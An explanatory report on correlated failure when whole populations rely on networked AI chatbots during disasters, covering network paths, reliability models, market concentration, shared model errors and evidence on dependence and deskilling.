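# Correlated failure when a whole population relies on one networked AI service during a disaster

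## How a request reaches an AI service and where it can be cut off

A networked AI service is an AI system that needs a connection to remote computers to work. Examples include chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and robotaxi fleets with remote support. The user's phone or car sends a request, computers in a data centre run the model, and the answer comes back over the network. Because many people depend on the same companies, data centres and phone networks, they can all lose the service in the same minute. Engineers call this correlated failure, meaning that failures tend to happen together. The risk is most serious in a disaster, when a storm or blackout can break the connection just as people have urgent questions. Researchers have published little on how people use AI in disasters, and most of the relevant evidence comes from power grids, phone networks and cloud computing.

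Suppose the power failed an hour ago across a whole region, as it did in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. It is a hot day, and a woman in a city flat asks a chatbot on her phone how long her father's insulin will keep in the fridge and what to do after that. A current model can answer this, but whether she gets the answer depends mostly on equipment unrelated to the model.

### The path of the request

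The power is out, so she can't charge her phone from the wall. Her home Wi-Fi, normally a second route to the internet, is also down, so the phone has to reach a cell site, the mast or rooftop antenna that serves her street. Cell sites run on mains power and switch to a battery when the mains fail. Battery life varies a great deal by country and site, but a few hours is common, and many sites have no backup generator.

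From the cell site the request travels over the backhaul, the fibre cable or microwave link that joins the site to the phone company's core network. The switches along the way need power too. The phone company then passes the traffic to other networks, often at an internet exchange, a building where many networks connect to one another. (Large cloud companies also run direct links to phone companies, so some requests skip the exchange.)

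Her phone must also look up the chatbot's numerical address in the domain name system, or DNS, and the request usually passes through a gateway that filters out bots and attacks. Companies often rent these functions from a supplier, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Downdetector and the real cost of no upstream dependencies* explains why such suppliers are hard to avoid. Downdetector is a website where people report outages. Its owner, the measurement company Ookla, built it to run in several regions and on several clouds because it has to stay up when a cloud company goes down. Yet it relies on one company, Cloudflare, for DNS, content delivery and bot protection, because this gives it cheaper bandwidth, faster pages and protection from sudden spikes in traffic.

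Next the service checks who she is. If the login system is down, she cannot use the model, even if her connection works and the model has spare capacity. After login, the provider's software chooses a model, checks whether she has exceeded her usage limit and finds a server with room for her question. Much of this happens in a cloud region, a group of data centres in one area that a cloud company runs as a unit. The model may run elsewhere. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks, describes a shift towards using large cloud sites for coordination and storage and smaller sites nearer to users for running the models. Where a provider does this, a request needs both sites to be working. The answer then returns to her phone across the same kinds of link, which must all keep working until the whole answer arrives.

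Ookla divides the provider's end of this path into four layers, described in the IEEE ComSoc blog post *Ookla*. The top layer is the product that users see. Below it are the provider's own systems for login, routing and capacity, then the cloud company's computers, databases and storage, and then an "edge and access" layer of DNS, gateways and bot protection. A failed prompt or an endless login loop can start in more than one of these layers, so users can rarely tell from the screen what has broken. Ookla's scheme leaves out phone networks, undersea cables and the user's own connection, which are the parts most likely to fail for the woman in the flat.

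### Availability of links in series

Each link has an availability, the chance that it works at the moment someone needs it. The links stand in series, meaning that the request gets through only if every one of them works. If they fail independently of each other, the availability of the whole path is the product of the separate availabilities:

A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

As an invented example, suppose that a few hours into the blackout, 90% of people still have a charged phone and 60% of cell sites still have power. Suppose also that the backhaul has a 95% chance of working, and that the provider has a 99.9% chance because it is in a distant region that still has power.

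| Link | Availability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Charged phone | 0.9 | 90% |
| Cell site | 0.6 | 54% |
| Backhaul | 0.95 | 51.3% |
| Provider | 0.999 | 51.2% |

She has about a 51% chance of an answer. The provider's availability of 0.999 amounts to about nine hours of downtime a year, and a provider that never failed would raise her chance by only a twentieth of a percentage point. If the phone company kept nine in ten cell sites running instead of six, her chance would rise to 77%. With only six in ten running, no improvement elsewhere can raise it above 60%, the availability of the weakest link. The real path has many more than four parts, and small failure rates add up. Ten links that each work 99% of the time make a path that works about 90% of the time.

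The multiplication holds only if the links fail independently, and in a disaster they don't. The same blackout drains her phone and the cell site's battery, and both run lower by the hour. With the four availabilities fixed as above, her true chance of getting through could lie anywhere between about 45% and 60%. It is lowest if the failures never coincide, because their chances then add up to about 55% (10 + 40 + 5 + 0.1). It is highest if the other links fail only when the cell site is already dead. For one person, then, a shared cause does not make the odds worse than the product suggests, and may improve them a little.

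Neighbours can lose service together if they all reach one provider through the same cell site and backhaul link. There is a 57% chance that the cell site, the link and the provider all work, in which case nine in ten neighbours get an answer, and a 43% chance that nobody does. The average share who get an answer is still 51%, but the actual share is never close to half.

### Four ways the service can fail its users

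In a provider-side outage, the AI company or one of its suppliers fails, and users lose the service whether or not a disaster has struck their area. The outage may affect every user or only those served by one cloud region. Other chatbots keep working unless they share the broken supplier, so a person with a connection can often switch.

In an access-side outage, the AI service keeps running, but people in an area can't reach it because they have no power or network connection. The area may be one valley or a whole country. People inside it lose every networked AI service at once, along with web search and online maps, so a second chatbot account doesn't help. Statistics on AI outages mostly miss this kind of failure. Ookla's figures, for example, rely on reports that users file on Downdetector, which they can't do without a connection.

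Overload occurs when requests arrive faster than the provider or a crowded cell site can handle them. Often some requests succeed while others time out, so people a few metres apart may get different results. A provider short of capacity could also prioritise some users, such as paying customers.

AI providers already get overloaded without a disaster. Ookla counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of daily problem reports in the United States. According to IEEE ComSoc's summary of the data, such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026 across ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Claude accounted for 39 of them, which Ookla attributes to rapid growth in use. ChatGPT had only two, though it had some of the largest spikes in absolute terms, often after a model update or a surge in demand.

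A growing service will collect more complaints even if it is no less reliable, so the rise to 51 somewhat overstates the decline in reliability. But growth does not seem to explain the whole increase. Claude's problem reports tripled from February to March 2026, while its web visits roughly doubled, from 290 million to 614 million. The visit figures are estimates by the traffic-measurement company Similarweb, compiled in *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) by the marketing agency Momentic. The comparison is rough because the reports are American and the visits worldwide.

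A service can also respond promptly with an answer that is false or unsuited to the situation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because they excel at some hard tasks but fail at others that look simpler, such as reasoning about physical space. Models have improved since then, but even a very good one can give wrong answers in a disaster if it lacks current information. Without access to that day's notices, it may recommend a shelter that has closed or tap water that the authorities have declared unsafe. Everyone who asks that model a similar question, wherever they live, may receive much the same bad advice, with nothing on the screen to warn them. In the other three cases, users at least know that they have no answer and can look for one elsewhere.

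### How many people would lose it

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to OpenAI figures reported in Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). OpenAI had announced its first billion active users only on 31 July, in a blog post that CTV News covered. The next 200 million took two months, according to Adam Fry, an OpenAI product lead cited in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

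Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, chief executive Sundar Pichai said in October (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). The count is monthly and grew by 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). It cannot be added to the other service's weekly total, because the periods differ and many people use both services. Both totals come from the companies themselves.

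Bengio and colleagues found that by early 2026 more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The market's concentration depends on the measure used. By web visits, Momentic gives ChatGPT 56.6% of the traffic to the seven largest chatbots in October 2026, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows ChatGPT's share of visits falling from about 76% in June 2025 to about 53% in May 2026. A month later, Hale (2026) published *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, but on Similarweb's web figures the share never fell below half, and it has since recovered a little.

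A more useful measure for correlated failure is the chance that two random visits went to the same chatbot, which is the sum of the squares of the chatbots' shares of visits. On Momentic's figures, that chance fell from about 60% in February 2025 to about 40% in October 2026 as users spread out across chatbots. A ChatGPT outage would now interrupt a smaller share of visits than in early 2025, while an outage at Gemini or Claude would interrupt a larger share.

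Web visits leave out phone apps, though, and in a blackout the phone is what people have left. ChatGPT had 493 million separate web visitors in September 2026, far fewer than its 1.2 billion weekly users, so much of its use must take place in apps. Estimates that include apps disagree widely:

- The firm Graphite puts ChatGPT's share at more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). On that figure, two random sessions would fall on the same service about two times in three.
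- OpenAI claimed earlier in the year that people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined, which works out at 80% of the time.
- The data company Apptopia, whose numbers Fortune (2026) published in February, saw ChatGPT's share of the app market fall from 69.1% to 45.3% in a year, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%.

Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) gives ChatGPT 76.85% of the clicks that chatbots sent to other websites in April, but this is a poor guide to how many people would miss the service. Session counts seem more useful because they give more weight to frequent users. However, Apptopia's figure is so far below Graphite's that it is unclear whether a ChatGPT outage would stop half of all chatbot use on phones or four fifths of it.

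All these shares are for brands, but rival chatbots that rent from the same cloud company or sit behind the same gateway can fail together, so the real concentration may be higher than these figures indicate. Market share also matters only for failures on the provider's side. In Spain in September 2026, ChatGPT drew 55% of visits to the seven chatbots, Gemini 29.7% and Claude 10%. If ChatGPT alone had gone down, the other 45% of that traffic would have continued, whereas a national blackout that took down the phone network would have stopped all of it.

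## Independent failures and common-cause failures

Two failures are independent if one doesn't change the probability of the other. For example, a phone breaking in Seville doesn't make a phone in Bilbao more likely to break. Failures during a blackout are not independent, because if one person in Seville has lost signal, her neighbour very probably has too.

The neighbours have suffered a common-cause failure, in which one shared event or component produces several failures. The idea is important in nuclear engineering because a reactor's spare pumps do not help if one flood stops them all. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 guide, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, counts failures as common-cause if they exist at the same time, or within a short interval, and result directly from a shared cause.

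In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides for engineers, Rausand divides a shared cause into two parts. The root cause explains why an item failed, and the coupling factor explains why others failed with it. If a software bug stops a login server that two chatbots depend on, the bug is the root cause and the shared server is the coupling factor. An engineer can fix the bug, but the next bug that stops the server will stop both chatbots again unless one of them moves to another server. Rausand's coupling factors are all similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff or location.

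Common-cause failures can happen hours apart. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a room that becomes humid. The damp makes every detector more likely to fail, but they fail one by one. Cell sites in a blackout also fail at different times, as their batteries run out.

Engineers usually treat cascades separately from common-cause failures. In a cascade, one item fails and its load shifts to a second, which then fails too. This could happen if one chatbot went down and its users overloaded a rival. Cascades also produce correlated failures, but they need a different remedy, because separate suppliers won't keep the rival running if it lacks spare capacity. Overlapping outages, such as some AI outages in September 2026, may come from a shared supplier, a cascade or chance, so timing alone isn't enough to identify the kind of failure.

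### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often put a number on shared causes with the beta-factor model. It splits an item's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a part with a shared cause:

λ = λ(independent) + λ(shared)

β = λ(shared) / λ

β is therefore the fraction of an item's failures that have a shared cause. In the model, a shared cause stops every item in the group, while an independent failure stops only one. If each item is out of action with probability Q, the chance that a shared cause has stopped them all is βQ, however many spares there are.

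Rausand reports typical values of β from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment. The standard has a checklist of about 40 questions about matters such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. The answers give a β between 0.5% and 5% for the controllers that trigger a safety shutdown, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the equipment that carries out the shutdown, such as valves.

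Even a small β can make a backup much less effective than it would be if outages were independent. Suppose someone keeps accounts with two chatbots, and each is down 0.1% of the time. If the outages are independent, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If β is 5%, shared causes stop both for about 26 minutes a year, and coincidences add another half a minute. A third chatbot would remove the half-minute but not the 26 minutes. The 5% figure comes from industrial equipment, and β could be much higher for chatbots that rent servers from the same cloud company.

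The model is crude because it assumes that either one component fails or all of them do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide notes that in real plants a common cause often leaves some components working. It describes the model as reasonably accurate for up to three or four redundant components and too pessimistic beyond that. For larger groups, the guide describes a model with two kinds of shock: a "lethal" shock, which disables every component, and a "nonlethal" shock, which gives each component a fixed chance of failing. A regional blackout is closer to the nonlethal kind, since some people will still have a charged phone and a working cell site.

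Engineers can also include a known cause directly in the calculation, as Rausand recommends for power failures and floods, and use β only for causes they can't list. For AI in a disaster, they would work out how a blackout would affect each link in the path, and use β for unforeseen causes such as a bug in shared software.

### How many people lose service at once

Suppose N people use a service and each has probability p of losing it on a given day. On average, Np people lose it. The variance, a measure of how widely the number swings around that average, is:

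Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Here r is the correlation between any two users' losses of service, or the average over all pairs if some are more closely linked than others. It is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if all users always lose service together. The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent users, and the bracket accounts for the correlation between pairs. A million users make about 500 billion pairs, so very weak correlations can matter. At that size, a correlation of one in a million doubles the variance.

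If a million users each have a 0.001 chance of losing service on a given day, an average of 1,000 people lose it per day, whether or not the losses are correlated. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, so the number stays between about 900 and 1,100 on nearly every day. If everyone loses service together, the number is zero on an average of 999 days out of 1,000 and a million on the other day, and the standard deviation is about 31,600.

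Most real cases lie between these extremes. The table adds two intermediate cases, and its last column shows how many people would go without help if neighbours and hotlines could assist 10,000 people a day.

| How people lose service | r | Average per day | Standard deviation | Average left without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 0 | 1,000 | 32 | Almost 0 |
| In 100 separate towns of 10,000, each losing it as a unit | 0.01 | 1,000 | 3,160 | 48 |
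| 5% of each person's losses shared by everyone (β = 5%) | 0.05 | 1,000 | 7,060 | 50 |
| Everyone together | 1 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 990 |

When failures are rare, r is almost equal to β, which is why the third row has a correlation of 0.05. But r does not measure how large the worst day can be. On average, about the same number of people are without help in the second and third rows. In the second row, though, a bad day usually involves two towns failing on the same day, while in the third it is a rare day on which all million people lose service.

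Adding users does not dilute a shared cause. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use the same formula for an average instead of a total, which means dividing it by N²:

Variance of the share affected = (1 − r)p(1 − p)/N + rp(1 − p)

The first term shrinks as the population grows, but the second doesn't contain N, so it sets a floor that growth can't lower. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives a similar floor for groups of AI agents that run on the same underlying model. The paper's numbers are illustrative, but the result follows from the shared model and does not depend on them.

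### Limited capacity to help

If people lose service independently, about 1,000 need help on a typical day and 10,000 places are plenty, because the number needing help would have to rise more than 280 standard deviations above its average before anyone went without. If everyone loses service together, a million people need help on one day in a thousand and 990,000 of them don't get it. An average of 0.001 × 990,000 = 990 people a day then go without help.

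In the second case, the help reduces the average number of people stranded only from 1,000 to 990. Doubling the help to 20,000 places would reduce the average to 980. Splitting the users into 100 towns that fail independently would reduce it to 48 with the original 10,000 places.

Sparing some people during a shared failure makes little difference to the average number left without help. Suppose a blackout happens on two days in a thousand and each user has an even chance of losing service during it. An average of 1,000 people a day still lose service, but each blackout cuts off about 500,000, and an average of 980 people a day are left without help.

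The assumption that 10,000 places remain available is also optimistic. Much informal help comes from people whose service still works, such as a neighbour who lends a phone. In a blackout, the neighbour's phone is dead too, and a hotline may be unreachable because it relies on the same failed network. Nagaraj and Lee describe the same weakness in banking, where the system can absorb one institution's mistake only if the others are not in trouble for the same reason.

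### If the average is the same, does correlation matter?

Correlation does not change the expected number of failures. If each of a million people loses service on one day in a thousand, each person loses it equally often whether or not others lose it at the same time.

The objection holds if harm is proportional to the number of people affected, as it probably is for much everyday chatbot use. If each person affected loses ten minutes on an email, an outage that affects a million people on one day is about as bad as outages that affect 1,000 people a day for a thousand days.

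When help runs out, the millionth person to lose service suffers more than the first, so total harm grows faster than the number of people affected. Harm can also grow this way when an institution stops working. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) makes this one of its criteria for systemic risk: the collective harm can exceed the sum of the individual harms because an institution stops working. A hospital can manage if one nurse loses access to a tool, but it may have to turn patients away if every nurse does.

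Insurers pay the claims of a few policyholders from the premiums of many, so they can run short if everyone claims at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that just three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. They advise insurers to exclude pooled risks that are currently uninsurable, such as losses from failures at those suppliers. This advice shows that insurers have to consider more than the average loss. As a warning rather than a forecast, they also describe a scenario in which an AI catastrophe causes about $100 billion of direct damage but reduces GDP by several trillion dollars, because insurers withdraw cover and the economy slows.

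Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of people affected. A nationwide outage makes the news, so officials may set up an emergency line and employers may excuse missed deadlines. Someone who loses service while everyone else still has it may get neither. Whether correlation increases the total harm therefore depends on what people use the service for, and the argument that it does is strongest where people need scarce help quickly.

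A better reply to the worry about correlation is that a large shared service may fail less often than many small ones. Suppose that sharing cuts each person's chance of losing service from 0.001 to 0.0001. The average number affected falls from 1,000 a day to 100. But if everyone loses service together, an average of 99 people a day still go without help, compared with almost none when failures were independent and ten times as common. Independent failures could affect 9,000 people a day without straining the 10,000 places. Which arrangement is better depends on whether the main concern is the nuisance of frequent small outages or the rare day when help runs out.

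### Failure at the moment of need

If harm is proportional to the number of people affected, the average harm is the same whether users lose service together or independently. The average still rises if failures are correlated with need, because the service then goes down in the hours when an outage does the most damage.

A service that is up 99.9% of the year can be down for 8.76 hours, and the annual figure doesn't show when. In a year with one 12-hour disaster, the service will probably work throughout the disaster if its downtime falls at random. If all 8.76 hours fall within the disaster, the service will work for only 3.24 of the 12 hours, or 27% of the time, even though its annual uptime is still 99.9%.

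The annual availability is a weighted average of the two periods:

A(year) = d × A(disaster) + (1 − d) × A(normal)

Here d is the share of the year the disaster lasts. Twelve hours is about 0.14% of a year, so A(disaster) barely affects the total. If the disaster lasted less than 8.76 hours, the service could be down for all of it and still have 99.9% availability for the year.

The difference in harm can be very large. As an invented example, suppose that an hour without the service does 1 unit of harm at normal times and 100 units during the disaster. If the 8.76 hours of downtime are spread evenly over the year, the total harm is about 10 units. If they all fall during the disaster, it is 876 units.

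The more useful figure is availability given a disaster, meaning the probability that a person can use the service while a disaster is under way. Nuclear engineers use a similar measure. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, the unavailability of a safety system is the probability that it is out of action when an accident or other challenge arises. A backup pump may sit idle for years, so its average condition matters only for estimating whether it will start when needed.

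For a networked AI service, the figure has to include phones, cell sites and backhaul as well as the provider. In the invented blackout example above, the provider was available 99.9% of the time, but the person in the flat had a 51% chance of an answer. The figure also has to be for a particular kind of disaster. A distant hurricane may leave a chatbot's users unharmed, while a local one cuts them off. A rush of worried people can also overload a service that has suffered no physical damage. In the worst case, called congestion collapse, the extra requests reduce the amount of work the system completes.

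Such a figure is hard to estimate because disasters are rare and each is different. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide likewise warns that plant records may not include rare events with grave consequences. A company may have five years of good uptime only because no disaster struck its users' area. It can still estimate parts of the figure from things that it or a phone company can measure, such as how long cell-site batteries last.

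### Shared errors from a working service

Status pages and uptime figures may not show that a running service is giving many people the same bad advice. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that connect applications to several AI providers, concludes that the most dangerous faults are overwhelmingly silent. The server returns the standard success code with a corrupted answer, and ordinary monitoring tools don't detect the fault. An uptime figure based on those codes would count the bad answer as a success.

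Navigation apps gave an early example of common-cause failure during the southern California wildfires of December 2017. Police in Los Angeles asked drivers to avoid the apps, the Los Angeles Times reported, because the apps were steering people onto open streets in neighbourhoods that were on fire. An empty street normally means a quick journey, but in a fire it may be empty because everyone has fled. The apps were running as usual, and the same fault could mislead any driver whose fastest route appeared to lead through the fire.

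Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The obvious danger is a shock that the algorithm handles badly, like the fire. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would have added an independent judgement. A firm that uses the algorithm also hurts its rival, because it is more likely to take the best candidate if it hires first.

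Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the firms' human evaluators that each firm would do better to use, whatever the other does. Yet the two firms together would hire better people if both kept their own evaluators. The result resembles Braess's paradox in traffic, where opening a new road can slow everyone's journey.

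The proof depends on competition, since two firms can't hire the same person. People could also compete for space in an evacuation if an AI service sent everyone down the best road or to the nearest shelter. The proof doesn't apply to a question such as how long insulin keeps, because a correct answer is just as useful when a million people receive it. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare, though it leaves open how large the loss can be in other models.

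Using several AI models would reduce shared errors if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Having the same developer raised the agreement by only two to seven percentage points, and more accurate models shared more of their errors even when different companies had built them.

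However, chance may be too low a baseline, because if a question has one tempting wrong answer, two people who have never met may both choose it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on how the researcher expects independent answers to look, and on which models and questions the comparison includes. Kim and colleagues' results are good evidence that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, but weaker evidence that they do so more often than human advisers would.

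Spiro (2026) reports a higher figure in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, after asking three models to forecast 568 events with known outcomes. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But 0.77 probably overstates the problem, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure without sharing any insight or bias. The models, which include GPT-4o, are also well behind current ones, but newer models may not have less correlated errors, since Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among better models.

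Models can also fail together when they read the same false information. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated stock market, where AI traders saw a signal of a share's true value. With ordinary commentary, every trade pushed the price towards that value, and their agreement was useful. The researchers then used the commentary to tell all the traders, falsely, that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. The proportion of trades in the right direction fell to 68% for one model, 54% for another and 42% for the third. When AI traders made up the whole market, the gap between price and true value reached five to seven times its baseline.

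A stock market is very different from a flood, and the researchers wrote the false commentary to be persuasive and unanimous. But in a disaster, many people also ask questions of a few models that may draw on the same online reports. Checking one chatbot's answer against another's gives some protection against an error in the first, but much less against a false evacuation notice that both used as a source.

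## What makes a population dependent on a service

People depend on a service to the extent that losing it leaves them worse off, given the best substitute they still have at that moment. The woman in the blackout wants to know how long insulin keeps. If only her chatbot had failed, she could have asked another chatbot or searched the web, and lost perhaps a minute. With the power and the network down, her best substitute may be the leaflet in the insulin box or a pharmacist within walking distance. If the leaflet answers her question, she hardly depends on the chatbot even then. But if she has thrown it away and the pharmacy is shut, she depends on the chatbot heavily, even though she may ask this question only once in her life.

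*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. An outage that leaves people unable to do what they urgently need to do would be a loss of control in this sense.

For a whole population, the substitute also needs enough capacity, since a pharmacist who can easily help one caller can't help 10,000.

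### Frequent use is a different thing

Someone who asks a chatbot 30 questions a day because it is slightly quicker than a web search may lose very little when it goes down. The number of people who use ChatGPT each week, 1.2 billion, is therefore a poor estimate of how many people an outage would harm.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both AI use and dependence, but for only ten people in South Korea. Each completed a questionnaire about relying on AI to get things done, scored from 6 to 36. The four who used AI more than 20 times a day averaged 21.5, while the two who used it six to ten times a day averaged 25.5. The lowest score, 16, belonged to a content creator in the heaviest-using group.

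The researchers recruited people for both frequent use and dependence, so a lighter user probably needed a high dependence score to get in. That alone could make heavy users look less dependent, even if they generally aren't. The questionnaire also measures how dependent people feel, which may differ from what they would lose without the service.

### How dependence could grow

Dependence grows if the service gets better or if the substitutes get worse. Let V be how well people manage with the service, O(before) how well they managed before it existed, and O(now) how well they would manage if it vanished today. Then:

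Loss = V − O(now) = [V − O(before)] + [O(before) − O(now)]

The loss when a service fails has two parts. The first is the benefit the service had added. The second is the erosion of the older ways of getting help, which leaves people worse off than if the service had never existed. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 in 100 people with an urgent health question used to get a good answer within the hour, and that 95 do now with AI. If the AI service failed and the figure fell back to 70, the loss of 25 would all be added benefit. If it fell to 50, the loss would be 45, and 20 of that would be due to erosion.

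The case for worrying about dependence mostly concerns the second bracket and rests on three premises: people lose skills they stop practising, institutions close older channels that few people still use, and employers cut staff and equipment that AI makes seem unnecessary. Any one of these changes could by itself make an outage worse than life before AI.

### Do people lose their skills?

The best measurements come from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Researchers can compare doctors' unaided performance before and after they have worked with the software, which directly estimates the second bracket.

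Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or a cancer in 28.4% of these colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cautions that the study was observational, that the two groups of patients differed, and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. However, the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, and that difference should have raised the detection rate slightly.

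*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial in Norway from November 2021 to June 2025, with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

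| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors' apparent retention of part of their gain disappears once the analysis adjusts for differences between doctors. Their odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 1.03 times those in the first (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The adjusted Polish ratio was 0.69, below both intervals. The Norwegian trial is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, though a smaller loss remains possible, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

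A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one centre for three years and covered more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. According to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the doctors did not get worse at finding adenomas without AI, and those who were already good at finding them got better. Okumura's team included developers of the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

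People can also learn from an AI tool. Customer-support agents at one company used software that suggested replies. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that they still outperformed agents who had never had the software when it was down, and that this benefit was larger for those who had used it longer.

So the first premise looks weak for trained people over months or a few years. It may be stronger for people who never learn the skill. One undergraduate in the diary study by Oh and colleagues had never done a coding task without ChatGPT, doubted that she could, and had little wish to learn. All ten participants thought that AI had got in the way of developing their skills. These are only impressions, but the colonoscopy studies can't test them because the doctors were already experienced. Every Norwegian doctor had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and the Polish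 doctors had each done more than 2,000.

### Closed channels and missing staff

When most people move to a new channel, the old one costs nearly as much to run for far fewer users, so an institution has a reason to close it. Companies removed many payphones and closed many bank branches for this reason after mobile phones and online banking arrived. How far AI is now causing similar closures is unclear. An institution can also keep a hotline open but leave too few people to answer it.

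People who don't use AI themselves can also be dependent in this way. If a clinic answers its phones with a chatbot, a patient who has never opened one will still struggle to book an appointment during an outage.

Cutting spare capacity can do harm even if nobody's skills decline. In a hypothetical call centre, 100 agents each answer ten calls an hour, enough to handle the 1,000 calls that come in each hour. AI raises each agent's output by a quarter, so the employer keeps only 80 agents, who can still answer every call. When the AI fails, each agent goes back to ten calls an hour. Together they can answer only 800, so one caller in five gets no help.

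In the formula, V and O(before) are both 1,000 calls and O(now) is 800, so the whole loss is erosion. If a disaster doubled the number of calls during the outage, the centre would answer 40% of them, compared with 50% before it had AI. If the employer had kept all 100 agents, the centre could answer 1,250 calls an hour with AI, and losing the AI would only return it to 1,000. The third premise therefore depends on whether employers use AI to do more work or to employ fewer people, which probably differs a good deal between a private call centre and an ambulance service.

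### When many people lost an AI tool at once

Economists treat bans and outages as natural experiments because they take a tool away for reasons that have little to do with how any one user is working that day. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Monday to Thursday of the week before the ban began with the same days of the following week, and compared the change in Italy with the change in Austria, France and Spain.

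The ban did not systematically change experienced programmers' overall output, although they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices had been losing time to faulty answers they could not easily spot. Current models write much better code, so novices might not gain from a ban today.

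The first version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), estimated that Italian output fell by around 50% over two business days, but the 2024 version supersedes it. A separate study of the ban, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that novices' productivity fell by 15.2% and did not fully recover in the four weeks after the ban ended, while more experienced users saw no significant change. Both studies found that experienced programmers lost little, but their findings differ on whether novices lost or gained.

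Small effects are unsurprising because programmers still had good substitutes. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard all still worked in Italy, and programmers could get around the ban with a virtual private network. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that the ban was short and that some of the programmers may not have used ChatGPT. Including non-users lowers the average effect. If a fifth of programmers used ChatGPT and each of them lost 10% of their output, average output across all programmers would fall by only 2%.

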